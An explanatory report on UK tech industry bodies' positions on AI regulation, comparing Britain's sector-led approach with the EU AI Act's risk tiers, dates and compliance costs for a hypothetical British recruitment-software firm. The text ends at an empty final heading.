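# UK tech industry bodies on AI regulation and compatibility with the EU AI Act

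## Who are these bodies, and which rules do their members face?

techUK, the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) and the Startup Coalition are British business groups that lobby the government on, among many other things, how it should regulate artificial intelligence. The firms they speak for sell at home and abroad, and the two nearest markets treat AI very differently. The UK has no general AI law: existing regulators deal with AI inside their own fields. The EU has one, the AI Act, and it binds many firms that have no office in any member state. Much of the argument since 2023 has been about how far British rules can differ from the EU's before the difference costs British firms more than it saves them.

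### The three bodies

techUK is the technology industry's trade association. In its brochure for prospective members, techUK (2026) puts its membership at over 1,100 companies, more than 700 of them small or medium-sized. Full members sell a digital product or service of some kind; law firms, consultancies and accountants can join as affiliates. A head count makes it look like a small-business body, but on its joining page techUK also claims to represent "some of the most successful large enterprises in the world". American companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon are members. The brochure has no breakdown by home country or by subscription paid, and no income figure, so the head count is a poor guide to who pays for the organisation. Its access to government is easier to measure. In 2025 it had 47 engagements with ministers and 283 meetings with civil servants, and it answered more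 than 100 government consultations.

The CBI is a general business lobby, and many of its members presumably buy AI rather than develop it. The CBI's *AI regulation*, its 2023 response to the government's AI proposals, reports over 1,100 corporate members, which together employ 2.3 million people, and nearly 150 member trade associations. Through those associations, the CBI claims to speak for 170,000 businesses. Most of these businesses are therefore members of the associations, which include techUK, rather than of the CBI itself, and both organisations can count the same software company among those they represent. CBI (2026), a summary of its lobbying in the first half of the year, describes the CBI as the only British representative in BusinessEurope, the Brussels-based federation of European employers' groups, and in the B7, the business counterpart to the G7.

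techUK is an affiliate of the CBI, and this matters for anyone counting voices. The CBI named techUK as one of the sources of the views in its 2023 response, and on liability, foundation models and regulatory sandboxes it simply pointed the government to techUK's more detailed answers. When the two bodies agreed that year on how to regulate AI, they were not two independent witnesses.

The Startup Coalition, formerly Coadec (the Coalition for a Digital Economy), campaigns for young technology companies. Its tone differs from that of the other two bodies. *The King's Speech*, its response to the government's programme of bills in May 2026, promised to "always lean on the side of radical growth" and judged the bills by whether they would bring radical change or only incremental improvement. The companies it represents also have a different problem with regulation, because a fifteen-person company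 with one product can't spread the cost of a compliance team over many products and countries as a multinational can.

### The sector-led model, and what British law there is

In March 2023 the Conservative government of the day published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles for the use of AI:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust
- organisations should be suitably open about their use of AI and able to explain its decisions
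- AI should treat people fairly and respect their legal rights
- someone should oversee each system and answer for what it does
- people should have redress, meaning a way to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

The government proposed that existing regulators apply the principles with the powers they already had, without an AI regulator or, at first, a statute. It described AI's core characteristics rather than writing a single detailed legal definition, and left each regulator to define the technology in more detail.

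Under the sector-led model, software that ranks job applicants needs no approval before sale. The Information Commissioner's Office can act if the software mishandles personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act if it discriminates. Neither regulator is limited to one sector, as Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he described the real choice as between existing regulators and a new one, since several existing regulators already work across the whole economy.

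Katherine Holden of techUK told the same committee that the UK had more than 95 regulators, and that some had probably not thought about AI at all. The white paper addressed this by proposing central functions inside government to monitor how the framework performed, assess risks that cross sectors, look for new risks, support AI developers and promote consistency with other countries. The centre would coordinate and advise the regulators, which would keep their independence. The government left open the possibility of a later legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, a step the CBI opposed.

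Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, told the peers that this design left a gap, because the white paper dealt mainly with the use of AI and very few British regulators had the powers to examine the companies that build the underlying models. EU lawmakers later wrote rules for those companies.

Three and a half years later, the UK still has no general AI statute. Firms must follow ordinary law on data protection, equality, consumer protection and product safety, along with a few narrow acts such as the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 on self-driving cars. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence" from the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the session. The speech addressed AI only indirectly, through a Regulating for Growth Bill that would create "cross-economy"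 sandboxes, in which firms try out new technology on real customers under supervision and with some rules relaxed. According to *King's Speech*, a note by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government could permanently remove some requirements if a trial went well.

Later in the year the government turned to the most powerful systems, and in October it tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in the hostile account *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. That would break with the 2023 model, because it would apply to developers directly. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported the same month that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and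 which risks they should cover.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek such an agreement before bringing in a dedicated AI law. The talks concern increasingly capable AI systems, so even if they succeed, a company that sells recruitment software will probably have the same obligations under EU law as it does now.

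### What the EU AI Act asks, and of whom

The AI Act is a single law for the whole economy that places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory keeps a copy of the original 2024 text. Amendments since then have not changed the Act's basic structure.

The Act's top risk tier consists of practices it bans outright, such as social scoring. The next tier is high-risk systems, which a company may sell only after meeting detailed requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and after a conformity assessment (a check, by the maker or an outside body, that the system complies). A system is generally high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, which includes uses in recruitment, education, credit scoring, biometrics, policing and migration. AI is also high-risk if it works as a safety component of a product covered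 by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, and that product needs an outside check. A system in an Annex III area can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, but its maker must document that judgement and register the system.

Some lighter duties concern transparency. Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and makers of systems that generate synthetic images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. Most other AI, such as spam filters, is subject to almost no specific duties.

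The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large models, like those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, on which other companies build products. Their makers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties mostly fall on the supplier when a British startup builds on someone else's model, unless the startup alters the model substantially. The startup is still responsible for its own product, and a product that ranks job applicants is high-risk regardless of who made the underlying model.

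These rules can apply to a British company even if it has no office in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, an online copy of the Act's current scope clause, shows two ways this can happen. Suppose a firm in Leeds makes recruitment software. If it sells the software to an employer in Dublin, it has placed a system on the EU market, and the Act applies to it as a "provider". If it sells only to a recruitment agency in Manchester, which runs the software in England and sends the shortlist to the Dublin employer, the Act still covers the firm because the system's output is used in the EU. The Act also covers the agency as a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

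The scope of the output rule is unclear. The preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, but the operative article omits the word "intended". If the Manchester agency forwards a shortlist to Dublin without telling its supplier, the supplier might be covered under the article's wording but not under the preamble's. A cautious firm would settle the point in its contracts.

### The dates now in force

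The timetable changed in the summer of 2026, so much of the published guidance is out of date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify and delay parts of the EU's digital law. Legislators split off the AI part and rushed it through before the main high-risk duties could start on 2 August 2026. It became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026. The rest of the package, on data protection, cybersecurity and data sharing, was still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarised the regulation for businesses.

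| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
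| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The European Union said in the regulation's preamble that it had delayed the date because the technical standards explaining how companies should comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them, and keeping to the old date would have raised costs. A British trade body might have made a similar complaint. But the requirements largely remain, and White & Case advised clients that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required".

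High-risk systems that reach the EU market before the new duties take effect, however, are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by the 2030 deadline. The Leeds firm could therefore gain by making its first EU sale before December 2027, but it may not gain much, because software companies often rewrite their products and a significant redesign would end the exemption.

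Smaller companies also get a simplified form for their technical documentation, which the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments must accept under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Small and medium-sized firms are defined by size, not location, so British companies appear to qualify. Machinery has left the main high-risk regime, and the Commission will instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. This moves the Act slightly towards regulation by sector, an approach that British industry tends to contrast with the Act.

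### Interoperability, alignment and mutual recognition

British business groups ask for UK rules that "work with" the EU's, a phrase that can mean several things. They rarely ask for the EU's rules themselves.

If a British regulator started to require a bias test for recruitment software, the Leeds firm would face different British and EU rules. Under *interoperability*, it could put its British test report into its EU file and do only the extra work the EU requires. Under *alignment*, Parliament would write the EU's requirements into British law, so the firm would have one set of rules to learn. The alignment would be "dynamic" if the UK also promised to copy later EU changes, such as the new dates above. The firm would still have to satisfy the EU's authorities, because identical rules do not oblige either side to accept the other's paperwork.

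*Mutual recognition* provides that acceptance. The UK can align and do a good deal for interoperability by itself, but mutual recognition needs an agreement with the EU. In the usual form, a British body checks the software against EU rules and the EU accepts the certificate. In a much stronger form, each side accepts products that meet the other's rules, so the Leeds firm could sell in Dublin after complying with British law alone.

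## Why did they back regulation by sector, and do they still?

The CBI and techUK backed the sector-led model in 2023 because they thought that an AI system's risks depend mostly on what people use it for, and that each field's regulator understands those uses best. By February 2026 techUK was calling for "significant reform" of the rules for medical AI, but its proposals would keep the sector-led model.

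Neither body ever thought the regulators could manage on their own. The CBI's *Regulating AI*, an early 2023 paper on the government's first outline of the model, made this point before the white paper came out. It gave the example of a financial services firm using AI, which might need to follow the Information Commissioner's framework for auditing AI, guidance that the Financial Conduct Authority was still developing, and coming changes to data protection law, without being told which took priority. The problem would be worse for cloud companies, which sell to many sectors. The CBI therefore welcomed the model, which had no AI regulator, but proposed a new body to do some of the work that such a regulator would do. Sarah Cameron of Pinsent Masons, who sat on the working group behind the paper, thought the British approach would need "relentless focus on coordination, coherence and consistency".

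### What the CBI asked for in June 2023

In its formal response to the white paper, the CBI opposed the possible legal duty for regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. Such a duty would, roughly, require regulators to consider the principles when making decisions but let them give other things more weight. The CBI argued that regulators already had strong mandates in their sectors, that a statutory duty could make them less flexible, and that a coordinating body would spread the principles better.

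It called this body the AI Governance Hub. The hub would give businesses a first point of contact for questions about AI, publish a roadmap through the rules, and work out what staff and skills the regulators lacked. It might also run a network of "roaming" AI experts to advise them. The CBI wanted the hub in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, within a new Office for Future Regulation. It feared that putting the hub inside an existing regulator would make that regulator the AI regulator by default.

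The hub would have had no enforcement powers and no basis in statute, so it would have depended on regulators' goodwill. The CBI itself criticised the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators that deal with digital markets, because it also relies on regulators choosing to join, which can leave gaps. The CBI recognised the need to win regulators' "buy-in" for the hub but did not say how.

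The CBI also wanted a sixth principle, on growth. The government's five principles all concern ways AI might go wrong, and the CBI worried that regulators who applied only those would overlook the benefits lost by not using AI. That worry is fair, because regulators tend to be blamed for accidents and seldom for products that never appeared. But principles such as fairness and redress describe an organisation's duties to the people its software affects, and a growth principle would give regulators a reason to relax those duties.

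The CBI wanted technical standards to stay voluntary. Many were unfinished, and it thought that making them compulsory could freeze their development. It also hoped that international standards would spare firms from complicated systems of formal recognition. Finally, it asked for better-resourced regulators, since a regulator short of staff approves new products slowly and can't keep up with the technology. Of the five requests, this is the only one that nearly everyone in the debate shared.

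### Does statute date quickly?

The case against a statutory duty rests largely on the CBI's claim that "concrete regulations will quickly become out of date". The EU's experience offers some support for this claim. Katherine Holden of techUK told the Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 that generative AI had left the EU "scrambling around" to update its draft Act. The EU's later decision to postpone the high-risk duties is weaker evidence, because it resulted from late preparation rather than new technology.

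However, the duty that the CBI opposed was short and general, unlike the AI Act. An obligation to consider fairness has no technical content that could become outdated. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute made a related point in June 2023 to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. The Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) reports that he told them regulators could base their work on fairness on the Equality Act 2010 and the Human Rights Act 1998. Parliament passed both long before ChatGPT, and both still apply. Holden quoted the Information Commissioner's Office, which had also said that existing laws apply to generative AI, but she did so to argue that many regulators already had enough power. If she is right, broadly worded statutes can remain useful as technology changes, and the CBI's argument is a stronger objection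 to detailed rules than to legislation in general.

Policy papers also go out of date. When the white paper was less than three months old, Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the same parliamentary group that it was "behind the debate already" on foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. Ministers can at least revise a policy paper without waiting for Parliament, which is the real advantage of staying out of statute. The CBI objected to the duty because it feared a loss of flexibility if the mandate could not change with the technology. A short act that let ministers update the principles would answer most of that objection.

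The duty that the CBI resisted also risked doing too little. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute called it "very minimalistic" and told the peers that some regulators privately doubted it would affect their decisions. He suggested adding reports to Parliament and a way to measure whether regulators had applied the principles.

### techUK and the startups

techUK liked the model as much as the CBI did and worried more about whether the government would pay for it. On the day of publication, in techUK's *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023), it welcomed a plan that reflected its own recommendations, and the government put a techUK quotation in its press release. Two months later the tone was more impatient. techUK's *Five urgent actions needed on AI by UK Government* (2023) called on the Treasury to commit money for regulators at once, and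 on ministers to settle what the various existing AI bodies were for. It also wanted experts in AI ethics to train the regulators, an international taskforce to work towards common standards, and a public debate that kept immediate problems apart from long-term ones.

In his remark about foundation models, Walker also said that everybody kept coming back to whether there should be "harder regulation" at the heart of the AI industry, to deal with problems that start with those models. He did not ask for a law, but he clearly did not think that sector regulators were enough to deal with those problems. The CBI's response a few days later gave the issue much less attention.

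The CBI and techUK disagreed about how independent the central function should be. The CBI wanted a non-statutory hub inside the Cabinet Office. Holden told the peers that techUK's members wanted a central function independent of ministers, reporting "almost directly to Parliament". With an election coming, they wanted the body to outlast a change of minister. She accepted that this would take parliamentary time, because an independent body would need a statutory footing. techUK was therefore open to legislation on how regulation was organised, which the CBI had ruled out.

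They also differed on how to define a high-risk use. The CBI proposed that the hub write optional risk frameworks for regulators. Holden thought a common framework was essential, because different definitions from different regulators would cause "considerable confusion". Her approach seems better for a company that sells one product to hospitals, banks and schools, though it moves the British model a little closer to a single list like the EU's.

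In July 2022 de Coverley Veale, Hallas and Friedlander (2022) wrote a paper on what AI startups want from regulation for Coadec, as the Startup Coalition was then called, which had over 2,500 startups in its network. The white paper came out eight months later, so the Startup Coalition's AI roadmap of October 2023 is a better guide to what founders thought of it. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, founders welcomed the sector-specific approach but feared that growing concern about AI safety would bring rules that would "stifle the sector". They also had more ordinary complaints, such as American salaries, British visas and the price of computing power. Founders apparently saw the sector-led model mainly as protection against something worse, and said less than the CBI about how to organise it.

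### The government's reply

The Conservative government responded in February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which has the same title as the white paper. The response kept regulation by sector and gave the business bodies part of what they had asked for.

| Request | Reply |
|---|---|
| No statutory duty on regulators (CBI) | No duty yet, but the government still expected to introduce one after a period without it |
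| A hub in the Cabinet Office (CBI), or an independent central function (techUK) | A central function inside the technology department, a steering committee, and a pilot advice service run by four regulators |
| A growth principle (CBI) | The same five principles |
| Voluntary standards (CBI) | Support for standards, with no move to make them compulsory |
| More money for regulators (both) | £10 million for skills and tools |
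| A sandbox across several sectors and regulators (CBI) | The advice service, which would help firms comply but not test products |

*Next steps on AI regulation in the UK*, a CBI briefing for members, listed the CBI's requests beside the government's response and made the result look slightly better than it was. It matched the request for "no statutory duty" with the government's promise not to rush, but did not mention that the government still expected to legislate for the duty later. The list left out the growth principle.

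The CBI was in the minority on whether regulators needed a statutory duty. Over half of those who answered the question agreed that a duty would strengthen regulators' mandates, and around a third wanted further, targeted legislation, often to give regulators stronger powers to investigate. Nearly a quarter warned that a duty would require more funding. Some thought that a rushed duty could disrupt innovation and recommended a trial period first, which the government adopted. Nearly all respondents agreed with the CBI that existing regulators should apply the principles.

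These proportions reflect the respondents' views and are weak evidence of what the country, or even business, thought. People chose whether to respond, and several creative-industry groups sent near-identical answers. The government's list of respondents is also incomplete. It names only those who used the online survey, and 150 of the 359 responses that officials counted came by email. The CBI, techUK and Coadec are missing from the list, but the CBI and techUK did respond, so Coadec may have too.

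### Gaps, weak powers and poor redress

Most critics of the white paper accepted the idea of regulation by sector but doubted that Britain's regulators were ready to do it.

Some fields have no regulator of their own. Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, gave the parliamentary group the example of AI in job interviews. The two regulators that can act on recruitment software each cover the whole economy, and no regulator is responsible for recruitment specifically. Birtwistle told the peers that central government's own benefits and tax systems had no regulator either.

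Regulators' powers are also uneven. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute explained that some regulators can write rules and others can't, and that some have to go to court to enforce anything. A financial regulator can hold a bank responsible for its chatbot, but often has no authority over the company that built the underlying model. Holden answered that many regulators already had enough power over large language models. She cited the Information Commissioner's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot, and wanted a central review of the risks before regulators were given any new powers. Birtwistle replied that this was true of "perhaps five or six regulators" and that dozens of others had nothing similar. Holden's examples, the Information Commissioner and the competition authority, are among the few with such powers. The government later agreed to review gaps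 in regulators' powers, which was close to what she had asked for.

The industry's case is weakest on redress. Most respondents to the consultation thought that people harmed by AI had no adequate way to challenge it, because they often don't know that AI was involved and because litigation is expensive. A majority also thought that requiring organisations to disclose their use of AI would improve transparency. The CBI opposed mandatory disclosure as a top-down rule that would undo the flexibility of the British approach. It preferred clear guidance from regulators on the principles, which it thought would help them improve routes to redress, and central guidance on who is liable when AI causes harm. Such guidance might help an applicant rejected by AI work out who is liable, but she would still have to find out that AI was involved and pay for a lawyer.

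Some of the criticism came from business. Roger Taylor, an adviser to the consultancy Accenture, supported the government's aims but predicted that its method would fail. He argued that rules work by making clear what is expected of people, so vague principles would create extra work for careful companies while less responsible ones prospered. Some participants at the government's industry roundtables asked for an AI regulator, or at least a lead regulator. In their *Response to the UK’s March 2023 White Paper* (2023), Sanchez-Graells and colleagues at the University of Bristol disputed the government's claim that the principles would improve on the existing "complex patchwork of legal requirements".

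The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a middle position in August 2023. It broadly agreed with using existing regulators but wanted the government to put the statutory duty before Parliament in the next session, before a general election could delay it. It warned that the UK might otherwise fall behind the EU and the United States and find their approaches too well established to depart from, as had happened with data protection. The government did not legislate for the duty in that session, and the election was held in July 2024.

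### The model under strain

Regulation by sector had its first real test in April 2024, when a dozen regulators published their plans for AI at the government's request. techUK thought the big digital regulators' plans showed the benefits of a flexible approach, but it saw a "desperate need" for more resources at the Equality and Human Rights Commission and at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. The MHRA had about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device and hoped to reach 7.5 within a year. The equality commission, one of the two bodies that might protect a job applicant from biased software, was also short of staff and admitted that it could not meet the new demands.

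The £10 million was too little to fix this. Spread evenly over the roughly 95 regulators Holden had counted, it would come to little more than £100,000 each. techUK thought it would help with particular projects but pointed out that it did not raise regulators' regular budgets. If no more money was coming, techUK wanted regulators to pool experts and computing power, with firmer central direction. Both bodies had asked for this coordination in 2023, and techUK was still asking for it after the government had set up its central function.

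The sector-led model ought to work well for medical AI, because the field has a specialist regulator, the MHRA, with real legal powers. Birtwistle had named it as one of the few regulators able to look back to the developer. Yet in February 2026, in its response to the MHRA's call for evidence on AI, techUK asked for significant reform. It wanted separate routes for lower-risk and higher-risk products, and clearer guidance on how to classify them. It also asked that companies be allowed to reuse existing evidence of a product's safety, and that low-risk updates be approved faster if they leave the product's intended use unchanged. techUK again called for better coordination, this time between the regulators and the NHS, the main customer.

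techUK complains that sector regulators can be slow and unclear too, and that a company can satisfy one public body only to face similar questions from the next, but it is not asking for a general AI law. The complaint does weaken the industry's 2023 claim that regulating by sector is the agile choice, because agility depends on the regulator. For software that changes every few weeks, an old, understaffed device regime may be no quicker than the AI Act.

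In 2023 the CBI asked for a regulatory sandbox that would eventually cover several sectors and regulators, because a single AI product often falls under more than one regulator. It got an advice service in 2024, but the "cross-economy" sandboxes in the Regulating for Growth Bill of May 2026 look much more like what it asked for. They suit the sector-led model because they loosen existing rules but keep the current regulators.

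A law on the most powerful models is harder to reconcile with regulation by sector, though perhaps less so with the business bodies' own position. They argued that regulation should follow use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The government accepted this in its 2024 reply and made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose systems. The CBI reported this plan to its members and supported the overall approach. techUK's *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI* noted that such models were the most exposed to gaps between regulators, described the possible binding measures without objecting to them, and welcomed the reply as a whole. So neither body's defence of regulation by sector in 2023 and 2024 meant that frontier developers should be left alone, nor did it commit them to supporting the clause that ministers tabled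 in October 2026. The 2024 proposal would have applied only to systems above a threshold of capability, while the new clause, at least in Smith's hostile account, reaches much further.

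## What does it cost a British firm to meet both sets of rules?

A British firm that sells a high-risk system in the EU pays mostly to comply with the EU AI Act itself. Differences between British and EU rules cost it less, because Britain has no general AI law that could conflict with the Act. The business bodies often treat these two costs as one.

### The complaints

In its 2023 response to the white paper, the CBI warned that "conflicting regulations and excessive burdens" could make it harder for companies to export AI products, raise the cost of obtaining AI goods and endanger Britain's standing as a place to invest. It gave no figures. The cost it mentioned was the one buyers of AI would face, rather than what exporters would spend on compliance, though exporters may pass that spending on through higher prices. A single strict law could also impose an excessive burden without conflicting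 with another. The CBI wanted the government to be ready to update its framework and regulators' mandates if changes abroad cancelled out the benefits of the British approach.

techUK was making a similar complaint before the white paper existed. techUK's *Regulating the Digital Economy after Brexit, what is the UK's approach?* (2022) described large differences between countries' digital rules as a barrier to trade. Britain had no need to "copy and paste" foreign rules, techUK thought, but it did need matching principles and equivalent standards. By September 2026 techUK thought the damage had begun. techUK's *Towards a UK–EU Partnership for a New Age* (2026) covers, according to its summary, "the costs that continued divergence is already imposing on business". The summary has no figure for those costs. In its programme for the Brussels launch, techUK (2026) valued UK–EU trade in digitally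 deliverable services at over $350 billion, which is the trade at stake and not the cost of divergence. The complaint is also much wider than AI law. MLex's *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (2026) reports techUK's fear that Britain and the EU will each try to build up their own technology industries and so split the European market.

The Startup Coalition objects to the EU AI Act itself. Its executive director, Dom Hallas, called the Act "an anchor weighing down AI startups" in Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). The article covers an open letter from nearly 30 founders and investors, including the chief operating officer of Synthesia, a London AI video company. It does not list Hallas as a signatory.

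The signatories asked for a pause and "a workable implementation plan", not repeal. Synthesia's head of policy, Alexandru Voica, worried about too little common regulation, saying that without a harmonised baseline each member state would interpret and enforce the rules differently. The EU postponed the high-risk duties a year later.

### Thirty people, Manchester and Munich

Suppose a British firm with 30 staff sells CV-screening software to employers in Manchester and Munich.

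In Manchester, data protection law treats the employer as the "controller", which decides how to use applicants' data, and the software firm as a "processor", which acts on the employer's instructions. The firm must secure the data, record what it does with them, and help the employer with a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to applicants. If the software rejects people without meaningful human involvement, the employer must tell them, let them contest the decision and offer human review. The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination in recruitment, including indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification. Neither law prescribes a bias test, but a sensible employer will ask the firm for one.

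Because of the Munich customer, the firm must also comply with the EU's own data protection law, the GDPR, from which the British version descends. One set of procedures can still satisfy both laws fairly well. *Digital regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, warns that this may get harder, because Britain amended its law in 2025 and the European Commission has proposed different amendments to the GDPR. This cost of divergence is partly Britain's own doing, but it would exist without any AI law on either side.

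The firm must also meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. It cannot use the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, because the exemption excludes software that profiles people. In the table, "shared" means one piece of work largely serves both sets of rules, "duplicated" means the firm does similar work twice in different forms, and "additional" means only the EU Act requires the work.

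| Task | British law | What the EU AI Act adds | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Help with the employer's impact assessment | A process covering health, safety and fundamental rights for the product's whole life | Duplicated |
| Data checks | No set test, but a need to avoid discrimination | Checks that data are relevant, representative and examined for bias | Shared |
| Technical documentation | Records of data processing | A file on the system's design, training and testing | Additional |
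| Logging | No general duty | Automatic records of the system's operation | Additional |
| Human oversight | Human review of wholly automated decisions | A design that lets the employer's staff understand and override results | Shared |
| Quality management | No general duty | Written procedures for design, testing and changes | Additional |
| Self-assessment | None | The firm's own conformity assessment, a signed declaration and a CE mark | Additional |
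| Registration | A data protection fee | An entry in the EU's database | Additional |
| EU representative | None | A written mandate for someone based in the EU | Additional |

These labels are judgements, and a lawyer could dispute some of them. Data checks, for example, count as shared because the firm can use the same bias test for both markets, but small firms may find the test difficult. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports a complaint from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance that data protection law restricts the sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that a company needs to test for unfairness.

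Six of the nine tasks are purely additional, and the firm takes them on when it sells in Munich, whatever Parliament does. Only risk management involves real duplication, and even there the firm can reuse much of its analysis.

The table would be different for other industries. The German bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with banking rules it already followed. A compliance head at the health software company Tiplu thought human oversight was the only "really new" element. Banks and medical companies already keep files and run quality systems for their regulators. Recruitment software has no regulator of its own, so the firm has to create more of these files and systems from scratch, though it duplicates less work.

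### What the estimates are worth

The best-known figures are out of date because they come from 2021, before legislators had finished the Act. In its impact assessment for the original proposal, the European Commission estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking that the system complied would cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

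The Commission had paid for a supporting study by a group that included the Brussels think tank CEPS. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, Renda and colleagues (2021) broke the requirements into tasks, estimated the hours for each and multiplied them by a wage. The total was €29,277 per system for a company not already doing any of the work. The Commission's figure is lower partly because the Commission assumed that companies would do some of the work anyway. Renda and colleagues also estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain.

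| Illustrative first-year total for the CV-screening firm | Cost |
|---|---|
| Quality system already in place, Commission's figures for the rest | €9,000–€14,500 |
| Everything built from scratch, study's figures plus the Commission's for checking | about €225,000–€367,000 |

The second total is roughly 25 times the first, so any single figure quoted as the "cost of the AI Act" probably rests on an unstated assumption about quality management. The cost for a 30-person firm should fall well below the top of the range, because the Act lets a company scale its quality system to its size. Neither total includes the EU representative, later maintenance or inflation since 2021. The UK government's impact assessment for the 2023 white paper is little help, because it compared ways of regulating AI within Britain.

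More recent research by Hacker and colleagues offers more evidence about the obstacles to compliance than about its cost. For a commissioned white paper, they held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 people. They chose participants from companies and civil-society groups working at German, European and global level to cover a range of opinions, so the sample can't produce an average cost and may not match British experience. Most participants broadly welcomed the Act, and the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was the complicated overlap between EU laws. This should concern the British bodies a little, since a company would still face that overlap even if British and EU AI rules were identical.

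Small companies fared worst. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana, said that a startup building high-risk products had to hire a regulatory officer "from day one". One such hire would be over 3% of our example firm's staff. Interviewees also described lost business that would not appear in any compliance estimate. Some companies avoided high-risk products altogether, and some customers moved to big suppliers because they assumed these would be more compliant. The head of research at Empion, a recruitment technology company similar to our example firm, complained that firms that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage while others ignored it.

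Uncertainty about the EU rules also costs firms money. In February 2026, techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* told members that the Commission had missed its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. That spring, techUK warned members that they couldn't yet rely on the expected delay to the high-risk duties. A careful company therefore had to keep spending money to prepare for August 2026, which it could have saved, as it turned out, by taking the risk of waiting.

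Compliance may also matter less than the bodies suggest. Of the 297 British AI businesses surveyed for the *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from outside researchers, 53% called access to equity a major barrier to growth. That survey is now old too, but Karim Palant of UK Private Capital, which represents investment funds, made a similar point in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He told the MPs that market access was less of an issue for software and that the problem was fundamentally capital, though his members would benefit from more of it. He thought British firms' understanding of EU regulation even gave them an advantage over rivals from elsewhere. Phill Robinson of Boardwave, a network of software bosses, put more weight on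 markets. He said a good American software company reaches $100 million in revenue in about ten years, while a British one takes fifteen. He blamed a mixture of capital and market access, but he was describing access to a single large market, and AI rules are only a small part of that.

### How many firms are exposed?

techUK's *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026) estimates that 36% of Britain's £412.8 billion of digitally delivered exports in 2025 went to the EU, or nearly £150 billion. This shows that the market is large. But the total covers all services delivered digitally, not only AI, so it can't tell us what share of British AI firms have an EU customer, still less how many sell high-risk systems there. An older figure gives a sense of the industry's size. Meyers (2024), in *In the UK’s plans for AI, Brussels still looms large*, counted about 3,000 firms developing AI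 in Britain, with £10 billion in annual revenue, and thought that many would have to follow the EU Act anyway.

In the same report, techUK estimates from its own modelling that a separate EU proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would cost the British economy £19.55 billion to £22.34 billion over five years. This estimate does not measure the cost of diverging AI rules. The proposal's highest tiers would require cloud providers to be owned and controlled from the EU, so a British cloud company could comply fully with the AI Act and still fail to qualify.

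There is reasonably good evidence that trade barriers in general hurt small firms most. The British Chambers of Commerce's *The Future of UK-EU Relations* (2026), which draws on annual business surveys since 2021, finds that paperwork, border processes and regulatory duplication weigh most on companies with few resources to absorb them, though most of these barriers are unrelated to software.

### One complaint, three conclusions

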